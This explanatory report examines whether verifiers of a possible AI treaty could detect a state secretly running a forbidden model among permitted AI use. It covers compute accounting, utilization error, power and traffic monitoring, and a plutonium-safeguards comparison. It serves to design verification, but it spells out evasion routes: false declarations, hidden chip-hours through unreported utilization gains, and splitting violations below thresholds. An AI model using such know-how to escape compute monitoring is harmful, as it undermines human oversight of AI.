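# Covert AI use hidden among permitted AI activity

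## What could be hidden, and what would hide it

A treaty on artificial intelligence could limit how capable AI models may become, or how much computing power a developer may use to train one, and still allow companies and governments to run approved models on a vast scale. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have begun to work out how states could check each other's compliance. Much of that work concerns the training of a forbidden model or the data centers that would house it. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers.

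A different problem arises after training is over. Suppose a state already has a model that exceeds the treaty's limit, and no outsider saw the training. Perhaps the state completed it before the treaty took effect, or copied the model from someone else. The state signs the treaty, registers its weaker models and runs them openly in large numbers, but it also runs the forbidden one in secret. A covert model is one that a treaty forbids or requires a party to declare, and that the party uses in secret. A listed model is one that the treaty's parties have registered and approved, and permitted use means running AI models in any way the treaty allows. The verifier is the body or state that checks compliance, and the declaring party is the state or company whose reports it checks. Could the verifier tell the covert model's computing, its data center or its results from permitted use?

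### Models, chips and data centers

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that developing a frontier model takes thousands of high-end chips several months. During inference, someone gives the finished model a question or task, and it produces an output without any change to its weights.

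*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, describes the two stages of inference. The chips first process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results. They then generate the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again at each step. Operators process many users' requests together so that each read serves all of them. Epoch AI calculates that the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, an open model, fill about 500 gigabytes at low numerical precision, and that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running the model could produce roughly 400,000 output tokens a second for requests of moderate length.

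A finished model is a file, so it is easy to hide. Baker and colleagues base verification on computing because stored data and algorithms take up so little space that searching for them would be far more intrusive than tracking what AI chips do.

Those chips are processors specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. One draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A data center is the building that gives thousands of them power, cooling and network connections, and the connected chips inside it form a cluster. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. In practice chips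 fall short of their peak rates by varying amounts, and any estimate of how much computing a data center could have done in a month has to account for that.

### Three kinds of cover

Covert inference most closely resembles permitted inference, so it would be hidden best there. A covert model can run on the same chips as a listed model, go through the same two stages and produce tokens in the same way. A verifier who knows only that a cluster spent the night on inference can't tell which model it ran.

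Ordinary data-center activity would hide the outward signs of covert AI use, such as electricity use, heat and equipment deliveries. Wasil and colleagues include satellite imaging and energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without another state's consent. Both are most useful where a large computing site is suspicious in itself. Under a treaty that allows mass deployment, it is not, because compliant sites also produce heat and use a lot of power. Wasil and colleagues also warn that energy readings may be too coarse to reveal anything except large violations.

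Permitted AI use could also hide the results of covert use. A state would use a covert model to produce software, scientific findings or military plans, and permitted AI already contributes to much of the same work. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites, about 47% of software developers used AI every day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. An unusual run of successes might still raise suspicion, but a verifier would then have to show that no listed model, with enough computing and skilled people behind it, could have produced them.

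### Four places to run it

How much of this cover a covert model enjoys depends on where it runs.

The covert model could run in a declared data center under a false declaration. A declaration is a party's own report of which AI chips it has and what it used them for. The party would report that a group of chips served a listed model when they ran the covert one. The covert model could also run in the same building on spare chip-hours that no declaration mentions. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. In both cases, the covert model has all three kinds of cover.

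An undeclared site cannot use permitted inference as cover, because an inspector who found the site would need no further evidence of a violation. It relies instead on staying unknown or passing for something else. Large numbers of chips escape outside observers today. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing in the country. However, these chips only had to get past export controls, which are easier to evade than a treaty with inspectors and a register of chips. The width of the range is perhaps more important than the median, since it shows how uncertain outside estimates are.

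The last possibility is government computing that the treaty exempts, most likely for military or intelligence work. The state does not have to report this computing, so it has no need to lie about it. Outsiders can see only the results, which can still be hidden among everything that permitted AI produces.

### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues break the verification of large-scale AI use into four subgoals. Each is a claim that the verifier has to be able to confirm:

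1. Declared uses are reported accurately, meaning that the party really did the training or inference it describes.
2. Declared uses comply with the rules, meaning that the models, data and code have the properties the treaty requires.
3. Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
4. No large undeclared clusters exist, either at separate sites or inside known data centers.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. Running a covert model under a false declaration would contradict the claim that reporting is accurate. Using spare time would contradict the claim about declared clusters, and a secret site would contradict the claim that no undeclared clusters exist. The remaining claim, that declared uses comply, guards against a party that declares the model openly and hopes the verifier's tests fail to show how capable it is. Exempt government computing is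 outside all four checks, so the verifier's conclusions apply only to chips that are not exempt.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one of the four claims to be poorly checked. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a non-compliant model 90% of the time and a hidden site 90% of the time, but undeclared use of a declared cluster only 20% of the time. A state that knows these odds will use the declared cluster, so the verifier will catch it 20% of the time, even though the average across the four checks is about 74%. In general, the regime is only as strong as its lowest detection probability. Raising the 20% to 40% would double the chance of catching the violation, while raising the 95% to 99% would not change it.

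Adding checks on the same claim, by contrast, improves detection, because each can catch what another misses. If two independent methods each detect half of all undeclared uses, together they detect three quarters. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff, and want every layer to address all four claims.

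The weakest-link rule is an approximation, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores cost, and a state might accept a higher risk of discovery to avoid building a secret data center. It also assumes that the state knows which check is weakest. A state that guesses wrong is more likely to be caught, so the weakest check sets a lower bound on the chance of detecting a violation that relies on one route. But a party could split a violation, staying below the thresholds for undeclared use and undeclared clusters while the two together exceeded what the treaty allows. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each claim at half the level that the treaty as a whole is meant to catch.

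A more serious limit for the present problem is that the framework covers only large-scale computing, by thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues say it may be possible to deploy a frontier model dangerously on a smaller scale, and that such a deployment could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. They expect staff interviews and whistleblowers to be weak checks there too, because so few people would need to know. Security features on the chips might do better, as might network taps (devices on data-center cables that record what passes through).

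### The size of the permitted background

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total has since been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which would put it near 35 million by the end of July 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 very large sites, some of them unfinished, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a higher total of about 44 million. Both totals are reliable to only about one significant figure.

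Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of this computing at the end of 2025, so a verifier could cover most of the world's chips by dealing with five companies. But it would also have to make sense of everything the chips are used for, which varies much more than who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the running total. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, systems that choose what people see on social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

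OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and inference took about half of its computing in 2025. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by the analysts at Exponential View of a worldwide total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, growing around tenfold a year. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that such totals measure computing effort more than real usage. That is a fair criticism of Google's marketing, but computing effort is the relevant measure here because a covert model's computation would be hidden among the permitted computation.

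A covert model could also use only a small share of data-center electricity. Data centers of every kind used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 55 gigawatts on average, according to an International Energy Agency figure that Enlit World reported in April 2026. A covert model on 5,000 chips would need roughly 10 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is less than one five-thousandth of that average.

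However, comparing covert use with the whole world's computing makes it look easier to hide than it is. A verifier with access to a site compares its chips with the declarations for that site. If 5,000 chips in a 10,000-chip cluster were running undeclared work, they would be half the cluster. The same number would be about 1% of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had the use of around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Without site access, the uncertainty is far larger than the amount of hidden computing a verifier is looking for. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's computing in December 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a spread of more than 900,000.

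### Rare violations and false alarms

The volume of permitted use also affects what a check can prove. Besides its detection probability, every check has a false alarm rate, which is how often it flags permitted activity. Each type of violation also has a base rate, which is how common it is among the cases the verifier examines.

Suppose a verifier examines 100,000 workloads in a month, where a workload is one computing job, such as a training run or a batch of inference requests. Ten of them used a covert model, a base rate of one in 10,000. The verifier's check has a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On average it flags nine of the ten covert workloads and about 1,000 of the 99,990 permitted ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged workloads used a covert model.

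The same check would have produced about 1,000 flags if the state had been honest. The violation adds nine, but the monthly count varies by chance by about 30 in either direction, so the verifier cannot tell from the total that something is wrong. It would have to follow up each flag. Baker and colleagues list responses to an ambiguous finding that range from requesting clarification to temporarily halting the cluster, and no state would tolerate a thousand of the harsher ones every month.

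A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged workloads, would leave about eight covert workloads and ten permitted ones, few enough to investigate properly. But this works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the first check flagged a permitted workload because, say, a customer was running unusual software, the second may well flag it for the same reason.

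## The case that permitted use hides a covert model

The calculation above assumed that the verifier has a check that flags nine covert workloads in ten. On the most pessimistic view, no such check is possible once a treaty allows AI use on today's scale. There are two arguments for this view. The measurement-error argument is that a verifier can only know a country's computing to within some percentage, and even a small percentage of a huge total is a lot of chips. The similarity argument is that covert and listed models use the same chips for the same kind of work, so even perfect readings of power and traffic would not tell them apart. Much of the support for both arguments comes from researchers who design verification systems.

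### An error that grows with the total

A verifier can estimate a country's unaccounted compute by adding up all the computing the country could have done in a month and subtracting everything that verified declarations explain. The remainder is never exactly zero, even in an honest country, because chips break down or sit idle between jobs and the same job takes longer on one cluster than on another. Over a 30-day month, 1% of a chip's time is about seven hours, which a fault and a slow restart could easily use up. If the verifier's estimate is uncertain by 1%, a violation of that size looks the same as an honest discrepancy. Because the error is a proportion, it covers more chips as permitted use expands, but a given covert model still needs the same number.

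The estimates given earlier for the summer of 2026 were 35 million and 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so 40 million is a fair round figure. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Applied to 40 million, those shares give the following amounts in H100-equivalents:

| | Total | 1% error | 5% error |
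|---|---|---|---|
| World | 40 million | 400,000 | 2 million |
| United States | 29 million | 290,000 | 1.4 million |
| China | 4 million | 40,000 | 200,000 |

The number of physical chips could be much smaller: 400,000 H100-equivalents is about 170,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips.

Even the smallest amount in the table, 40,000 chips, is eight times the 5,000-chip deployment considered earlier. The United States figure, 290,000, is close to the size of the largest AI data center in the world in June 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000.

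If the world's total AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a constant 1% error would equal about a million H100-equivalents by the summer of 2027. Counting in H100-equivalents also understates how fast chips are improving at inference. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold over a year. A verifier whose error stayed at 1% would therefore have left room for more than four times as much hidden agentic inference as the year before.

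An error as low as 1% or even 5% would be hard to achieve. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. The range given earlier for chips smuggled into China is wider still, and according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reporting account for less than half of the median estimate. Inspectors inside the data centers could count the chips far more accurately, but they would still have to work out how much computing each chip had done.

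Averaging over many sites reduces only the errors that differ from site to site. If a country has 100 sites of equal size and the verifier's errors at each are independent, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the error on the national total falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A 1% shortfall across the whole country would then be obvious. But if the verifier misjudges how efficiently a common type of chip runs a popular model, the same bias enters the accounts of every site that uses that combination, and adding up more sites does not remove it. The measurement-error argument therefore depends on shared bias, and utilization is the most likely source. Baker and colleagues list it among the open technical problems, because nobody has a reliable method for estimating the best utilization a given workload could reach on a given cluster, or how much power it should draw.

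### The same work on the same chips

Better measurement would shrink the amounts in the table. It would do little about a covert model that runs under a false declaration, because every chip-hour would have a false explanation.

Electricity use and heat depend on how hard the chips are working, and a covert model uses the chips the same way as a listed one. Traffic in and out of the building consists of questions and answers. At roughly four characters a token, a rack that generates 400,000 tokens a second sends out less than two megabytes of text a second, whichever model wrote it.

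Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered whether a verifier could classify what chips are doing from external measurements such as power consumption. They thought this would likely be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the verifier, but might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record the measurements each type of workload actually produces. They also note that power readings for a whole data center are of little use if the building also hosts power-hungry work unrelated to AI.

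One physical method that Scher and Thiergart do find promising separates training from inference. Chips that train a model together must exchange very large amounts of data, while chips doing inference only need to send out text. An operator could wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve a model to users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. This would be a strong safeguard against covert training, but it would not stop an operator from running a covert model that is already trained, because it allows inference.

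Computing totals can also fail to reveal a covert model. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips spends 40% of its computing on training and 60% on inference. If 1,000 of the inference chips switch from a listed model to a covert one, the site still spends 60% on inference. The training total doesn't change either, because the covert model was trained earlier or elsewhere. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that neither a model's total training computation nor the ratio of training to inference would be sufficient against covert development or deployment. These figures reveal little about whether a model is approved or what people use it for. When people use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, even the weights are the ones the verifier expects. Cankaya treats this violation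 as the most challenging of all.

The strongest reply is that two models rarely behave identically. A larger model reads more weights from memory for each token, and a model that reasons at length keeps its chips busy for longer on each question. A detailed enough power recording might show these differences. However, listed models would also differ from one another in these ways, and even a single listed model's power draw changes with the number of requests it handles at once. A verifier might therefore notice a change at a site without being able to tell whether the new workload was forbidden.

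The verifier could try to track the model instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that to verify any property of all the inference a model does, such as whether anyone uses it to make weapons, the verifier must know of every running copy, and the required oversight must apply to each known copy. They call this difficult and think the most promising approach is to confine the model's weights to a few closely monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop the developer itself from removing them. That could work for a model the verifier knows about, but to rule out a covert model the verifier would have to show that no copy is running anywhere. A state that hid the weights before the treaty began would never have placed them under guard.

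Small deployments are the hardest to detect. Sensors have margins of error, and Baker and colleagues add that existing and proposed verification methods often rely on random sampling and approximation, which may make it hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They also note that testing the AI products a country offers to the public would miss any model the state keeps for itself.

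### The precedent of plutonium reprocessing

Nuclear inspectors have faced the percentage problem for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which a state could use in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects such plants to check that none goes missing. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but once the fuel is dissolved they have to measure it. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, material entering the plant is even harder to account for than material leaving it, because at first only reactor calculations indicate what the used rods contain.

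If the plant's records show more plutonium than inspectors can find, the shortfall is called "material unaccounted for". Someone may have taken the missing plutonium, or it may have gone out with the waste or stuck to the inside of the equipment. The shortfall may also be a measurement error. According to *Unsafeguardable*, a study of enrichment and reprocessing, the IAEA defines 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

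In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the agency could not meet this goal at large plants. Lyman (2005) revisited the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller's example was the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, with a capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman's figures imply that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through it each year. A significant quantity is about 0.1% of that, while measurement errors at reprocessing plants were typically around 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 75 kilograms, or about nine significant quantities.

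The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was larger still. The IAEA calculated it by multiplying the plutonium that passed through between two inventories by the relative measurement error and by 3.29. The typical size of a chance error, called the standard error, is 75 kilograms here. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors should raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 123 kilograms. For a real loss to exceed that level 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The total is 3.29 standard errors, or about 246 kilograms, which is more than 30 significant quantities. A loss of only 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

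By the same formula, the table of AI chips is too optimistic about what a verifier could detect. If the verifier's estimate has a standard error of 1%, the smallest amount the verifier could reliably detect is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 130,000 in China.

Miller's critique did not rule out better methods, such as drawing up the accounts more often, which the industry calls near-real-time accounting. Only about 144 kilograms of plutonium would pass through a plant like Rokkasho in a week, and for that amount the formula gives a threshold of under 5 kilograms. Miller therefore found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so in practice the operator has to estimate the plutonium still inside the equipment, which brings back some of the error. A slow loss is also harder to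 detect than a sudden one, because eight kilograms spread over a year is about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly error of 1.4 kilograms.

Inspectors also rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container. Seals and cameras do not measure plutonium, so their accuracy does not depend on how much the plant handles. This is a great advantage when measurement is poor. At Tokai, also in Japan, instruments could measure some contaminated plutonium scrap only to within 10 to 50%, according to Lyman.

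By 2005 the results were mixed at best. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, the unaccounted material had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of the trouble was powder clinging to the equipment, which instruments could measure only to within about 15%, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a leak released 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the building, and nobody noticed the loss for eight months. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational". Even so, the first warning came from the plant's accounting staff rather than its safety instruments.

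Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the agency, concluded that the fundamental limits had hardly changed since 1990. The expected measurement error was still 1% in 2001. The designers of Rokkasho's more modern system mostly credited open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, which rivals in an AI treaty could not count on.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel rods. A data center can also keep records continuously, without stopping work for an inventory. A verifier could close the accounts of one 10,000-chip cluster every week, and a 1% error would then be about 100 chips. This makes a concentrated violation much harder to hide, though it does not remove a bias that all clusters share.

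In other ways, chip use is harder to account for than plutonium. Missing plutonium still exists, and at Tokai the operator could take the equipment apart and look for it, but a chip-hour leaves nothing to measure afterward unless it was recorded at the time. Stolen plutonium also has to leave the building, where a camera may catch it, while a covert model runs on chips that stay in place and its output leaves as text. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras in data centers mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. The cameras would do that well, but they would not show what the chips were running.

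### From totals to individual workloads

A verifier who knows only total chips, electricity or traffic cannot rule out a covert model. Near-real-time accounting and seals improved on totals by tracking smaller quantities or checking something other than quantity. The AI equivalent would be to examine individual workloads, and neither argument shows that this must fail.

Suppose the data centers keep a sealed record of every request, and the verifier picks one in a thousand at random for close examination. If a covert model handled 3,000 requests, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance does not depend on the number of permitted requests. Cankaya makes the more general point that a state trying to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection every time, because a random sample that catches it once is enough to expose it.

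This result assumes that the records include the covert requests and that a close examination would recognize one. Power meters can't guarantee either. The verifier would also have to determine whether an anomaly came from cheating or a malfunction, which, as Cankaya observes, can't be told from the technical mismatch itself. Tokai's missing plutonium took years to resolve for much the same reason. Doubling permitted use would double the number of requests to examine and, other things being equal, the number of false alarms, but the chance of sampling a covert request would still be 95%.

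## The case for accounting for all computing time

Checking one request in a thousand exposes a covert model only if the records include the covert requests, and a state that leaves them out has nothing to fear from the sample. Supporters of compute accounting reply that the chips limit how much a party can leave out. A chip that spends an hour running a covert model cannot spend that hour on permitted work, so declarations that omit the covert work will be an hour short. The verifier does not have to recognize the covert model or tell its power draw from a listed model's. It only has to calculate the unaccounted compute:

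unaccounted compute = chip-hours available − chip-hours that verified declarations explain

The account has to cover every chip, because a company that is monitored on only some of its chips can obey almost any limit on those and break it on the rest. Lifland (2026) makes this point about limits on AI research in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and it also applies to a ban on a particular model.

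### Counting the hours

Cloud companies already do some of this accounting. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies record how customers use their hardware in order to bill them, and could probably use the same data to tell whether a large workload is training or inference. Baker and colleagues go further by comparing the computing that took place with the amount that declarations explain. If the declarations explain a large enough share, nobody can have made large undeclared use of the declared clusters. This conclusion does not extend to clusters that the party never declared.

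The available time is the easier quantity to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting an electricity meter to the unit that distributes power to each server and protecting it with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors would read the meters' logs on site and under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also check a random sample of the meters for unauthorized functions that might expose those secrets. Because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, the meters would also show how long the chips sat idle.

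Finer measurement reduces the error but costs more. A few standard meters can record the power draw of a whole data center, but that total includes cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the verifier has to subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids the subtraction, but it could require redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors, one between each chip and its power supply.

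The explained time is much harder to establish. A declaration describes work, such as the number of tokens a listed model produced, and the verifier has to convert that work into hours. The conversion depends on utilization, which according to Baker and colleagues ranges from below 1% to around 90% across workloads, hardware and software. The same chip can therefore do very different amounts of work in an hour.

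### From declared work to chip-hours

Baker and colleagues set out three methods. The simplest assumes that the party ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

The operations are the individual calculations that the declared models needed. A verifier can work out their number from the model, data and code, or rerun part of the workload with software that counts them. The verifier can find the chip's peak rate by comparing the chip with a known one or, for more precision, by removing its layers one by one and scanning them. Taking the manufacturer's word would be risky if the manufacturer and the declaring party come from the same country. The verifier doesn't know the utilization, so it assumes a high value so that the declared work accounts for as few hours as possible.

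Another method estimates computation from electricity use. The verifier records each chip's power draw through the month, multiplies it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and adds up the results. The verifier then compares this estimate of all the operations performed with the declared total. During training, the hardware usually performs more operations than the model requires, because repeating a calculation can be quicker than fetching its stored result from memory. A treaty would have to cap this repetition, and banning it would make training substantially less efficient. Inference involves no such repetition by default, so the method suits a treaty's permitted inference better than training.

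Its weakness is the conversion from energy to operations. The number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed, the traffic to and from memory, and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A verifier might be able to tell only that a chip did either a certain number of operations of one kind or a larger number of another. A dishonest party would then declare whichever option left more computing unaccounted for. To counter this, Baker and colleagues would accept only declarations that, taken as a whole, assign work to chips in a nearly efficient way.

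The last method uses physical signatures, the patterns that workloads leave over time in a chip's power draw or data traffic. The verifier first confirms a declared workload, then determines its expected signature by running it on similar trusted hardware or having the party model it. Every chip-hour with that signature counts as explained. This avoids estimating utilization, but it fails if a party can do the same work in fewer hours without changing the signature. Baker and colleagues list this as a question for research.

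A verifier could combine signatures with the utilization formula. If the party made its software run faster than the verifier assumed, the change might also alter the signature, which would give the verifier a reason to look more closely.

### A month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Over a 30-day month, or 720 hours, the cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours. The party declares workloads that needed 1.96 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier confirms them. At an assumed utilization of 40%, each chip does 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for 6.8 million chip-hours. The remaining 400,000 chip-hours, or 5.6%, are equivalent to about 560 chips running all month. Faults and restarts might explain much of this gap.

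Now suppose that the party's engineers had raised utilization to 50% without telling anyone. The same declared work then took only 5.44 million chip-hours. The party had 1.76 million left for other use, or 24% of the month, equivalent to more than 2,400 chips. The verifier's account would still show 5.6%. A much smaller mistake matters too:

| True utilization | Time the declared work took | Time actually free |
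|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.80 million chip-hours | 5.6% |
| 42% | 6.48 million chip-hours | 10% |
| 45% | 6.04 million chip-hours | 16% |
| 50% | 5.44 million chip-hours | 24% |

If the assumed utilization is off by two percentage points, the free time almost doubles. Meters that only distinguish busy chips from idle ones would not detect this, since the chips could be busy the whole time in every row.

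Overstating the work has the same effect as understating utilization. If a party served its customers with a somewhat smaller model than it declared, the formula would credit the party with operations it never performed. Baker and colleagues observe that small customers might not notice the substitution. The balance therefore counts only verified declarations and depends on a separate check of the inference itself, such as recomputation.

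### The cost of assuming high utilization

The verifier could respond to the example by assuming 50% from the start. If a party reached 50%, the verifier would then see a gap of 24%, which is all the time the party had free. The formula never understates unaccounted compute if no party can exceed the assumed figure and the other figures in the account are right.

An honest party could show the same gap. Suppose it ran the same declared work at 40% utilization and used 6.8 million chip-hours. The formula assumes 50% utilization, so it credits the party with only 5.44 million and leaves a gap of 24%, although nearly all of the party's computing time went into permitted work. The two parties have the same number of chips and declare the same number of operations, so their accounts are identical. Tolerating a 24% gap under a treaty would let the dishonest party use about 2,400 chips as it likes,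 but treating the gap as a violation would mean accusing the honest party of hiding that many.

Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best utilization anyone can achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and helping honest parties reach it. The money a party saves through better utilization might cover the cost of the help. But a state might not want to teach a rival how to get more out of its chips. Baker and colleagues think the rival's gain would be modest, at least in training, because developers commonly reach about half the theoretical limit already.

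Inference, the kind of work that matters most here, makes the estimate harder. An operator that promises quick replies may process fewer requests together, so each reading of the model's weights serves fewer users and the chips complete fewer operations an hour. An operator running the same model overnight on a long queue of documents can fill every batch. Two honest operators could therefore have considerably different utilization. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a party may have good reasons to give up throughput for speed, and suggest that the verifier might confirm such a claim by checking from the customer's side that replies arrive quickly.

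The only way to help the verifier without hurting honest parties is to narrow the range of plausible utilization for each workload. A verifier could start with the utilization that similar workloads have achieved on similar clusters, then refine the estimate by modeling how the calculations and memory traffic fit together. Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain. To keep the resulting error to about 5% of the declared time, the verifier would have to know utilization to within about 5% of its value, or two percentage points if the true figure is 40%. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, an error of that size could still hide covert use equivalent to about 500 chips.

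The chips may also do non-AI work, such as physical simulation or graphics. An account of all computing time has to cover those hours too, and the operation counts for AI models don't apply to them. Baker and colleagues' simplest solution is to move such work to other kinds of processor. Where this is impractical, the verifier could examine the code or data movements to confirm that the work is not AI, or develop a separate verification procedure for it. If the work isn't sensitive, the party can let inspectors examine it.

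### A disclosure scheme for AI companies

The most detailed recent plan for such an account is meant for companies rather than a treaty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI developers publish how they divide their computing between research that makes AI more capable and everything else, so that a company can prove it has slowed its research. This requires an account of all the company's computing, so many of the same methods would also work for a treaty that bans covert models.

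Each company would log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time window. For research jobs, the entry would also include the owner, the code and the datasets, with links to the AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For inference, whether for customers or for the company itself, the entry would include the model, the number of tokens, the user's access key and whether the data feeds into training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data. Programs that monitor other workloads would have their own entries, linked to the workloads they monitor.

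The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would together sort the workloads into published categories: serving customers, safeguards against misuse, research that advances capabilities, and research that doesn't. Idle time would be a separate category covering spare chips on standby, breakdowns, and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing, serving customers 19%, and idle chips 7%.

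The company could publish these figures every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify each report. The report would describe the company's estimation methods, the likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge the classification. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for instance by including the figures in the company's financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully, but they recognize that it would not rule out deliberate deception or a conspiracy unknown to the company's leaders.

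Dean and Larsen do not think logging and an ordinary audit would withstand a determined cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a projection for a proposed system. When they reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) explained that they had published relatively quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

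An error of 6% would be good enough for their purpose. They consider a cap of 15% on capabilities research. If the error is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might be spending 21%, which is still far below the 64% in the illustration. Someone looking for a covert model needs much greater precision. A 6% error would be 75,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025. The smaller figure is 15 times the size of the 5,000-chip deployment considered earlier. The 5.6% gap on the 10,000-chip cluster would also fall within the error.

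A treaty could make the accounts more precise by checking each cluster separately, much as near-real-time accounting did for plutonium. It would also need stronger evidence for two entries in the log, idle time and the model used. A party with something to hide could record busy chips as idle, so the verifier should measure idle time with its own meters. The model entry is a bigger problem, because the operator writes it and confirming that the hours add up does not confirm that the named model used them.

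### Detecting training from a chip's own sensors

Accounting by signature requires physical measurements that show what kind of work a chip is doing, and two studies in 2026 tested whether such measurements can do this. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Collecting nine such readings once a second does not noticeably slow the work, and it reveals nothing directly about the model's weights or the user's data.

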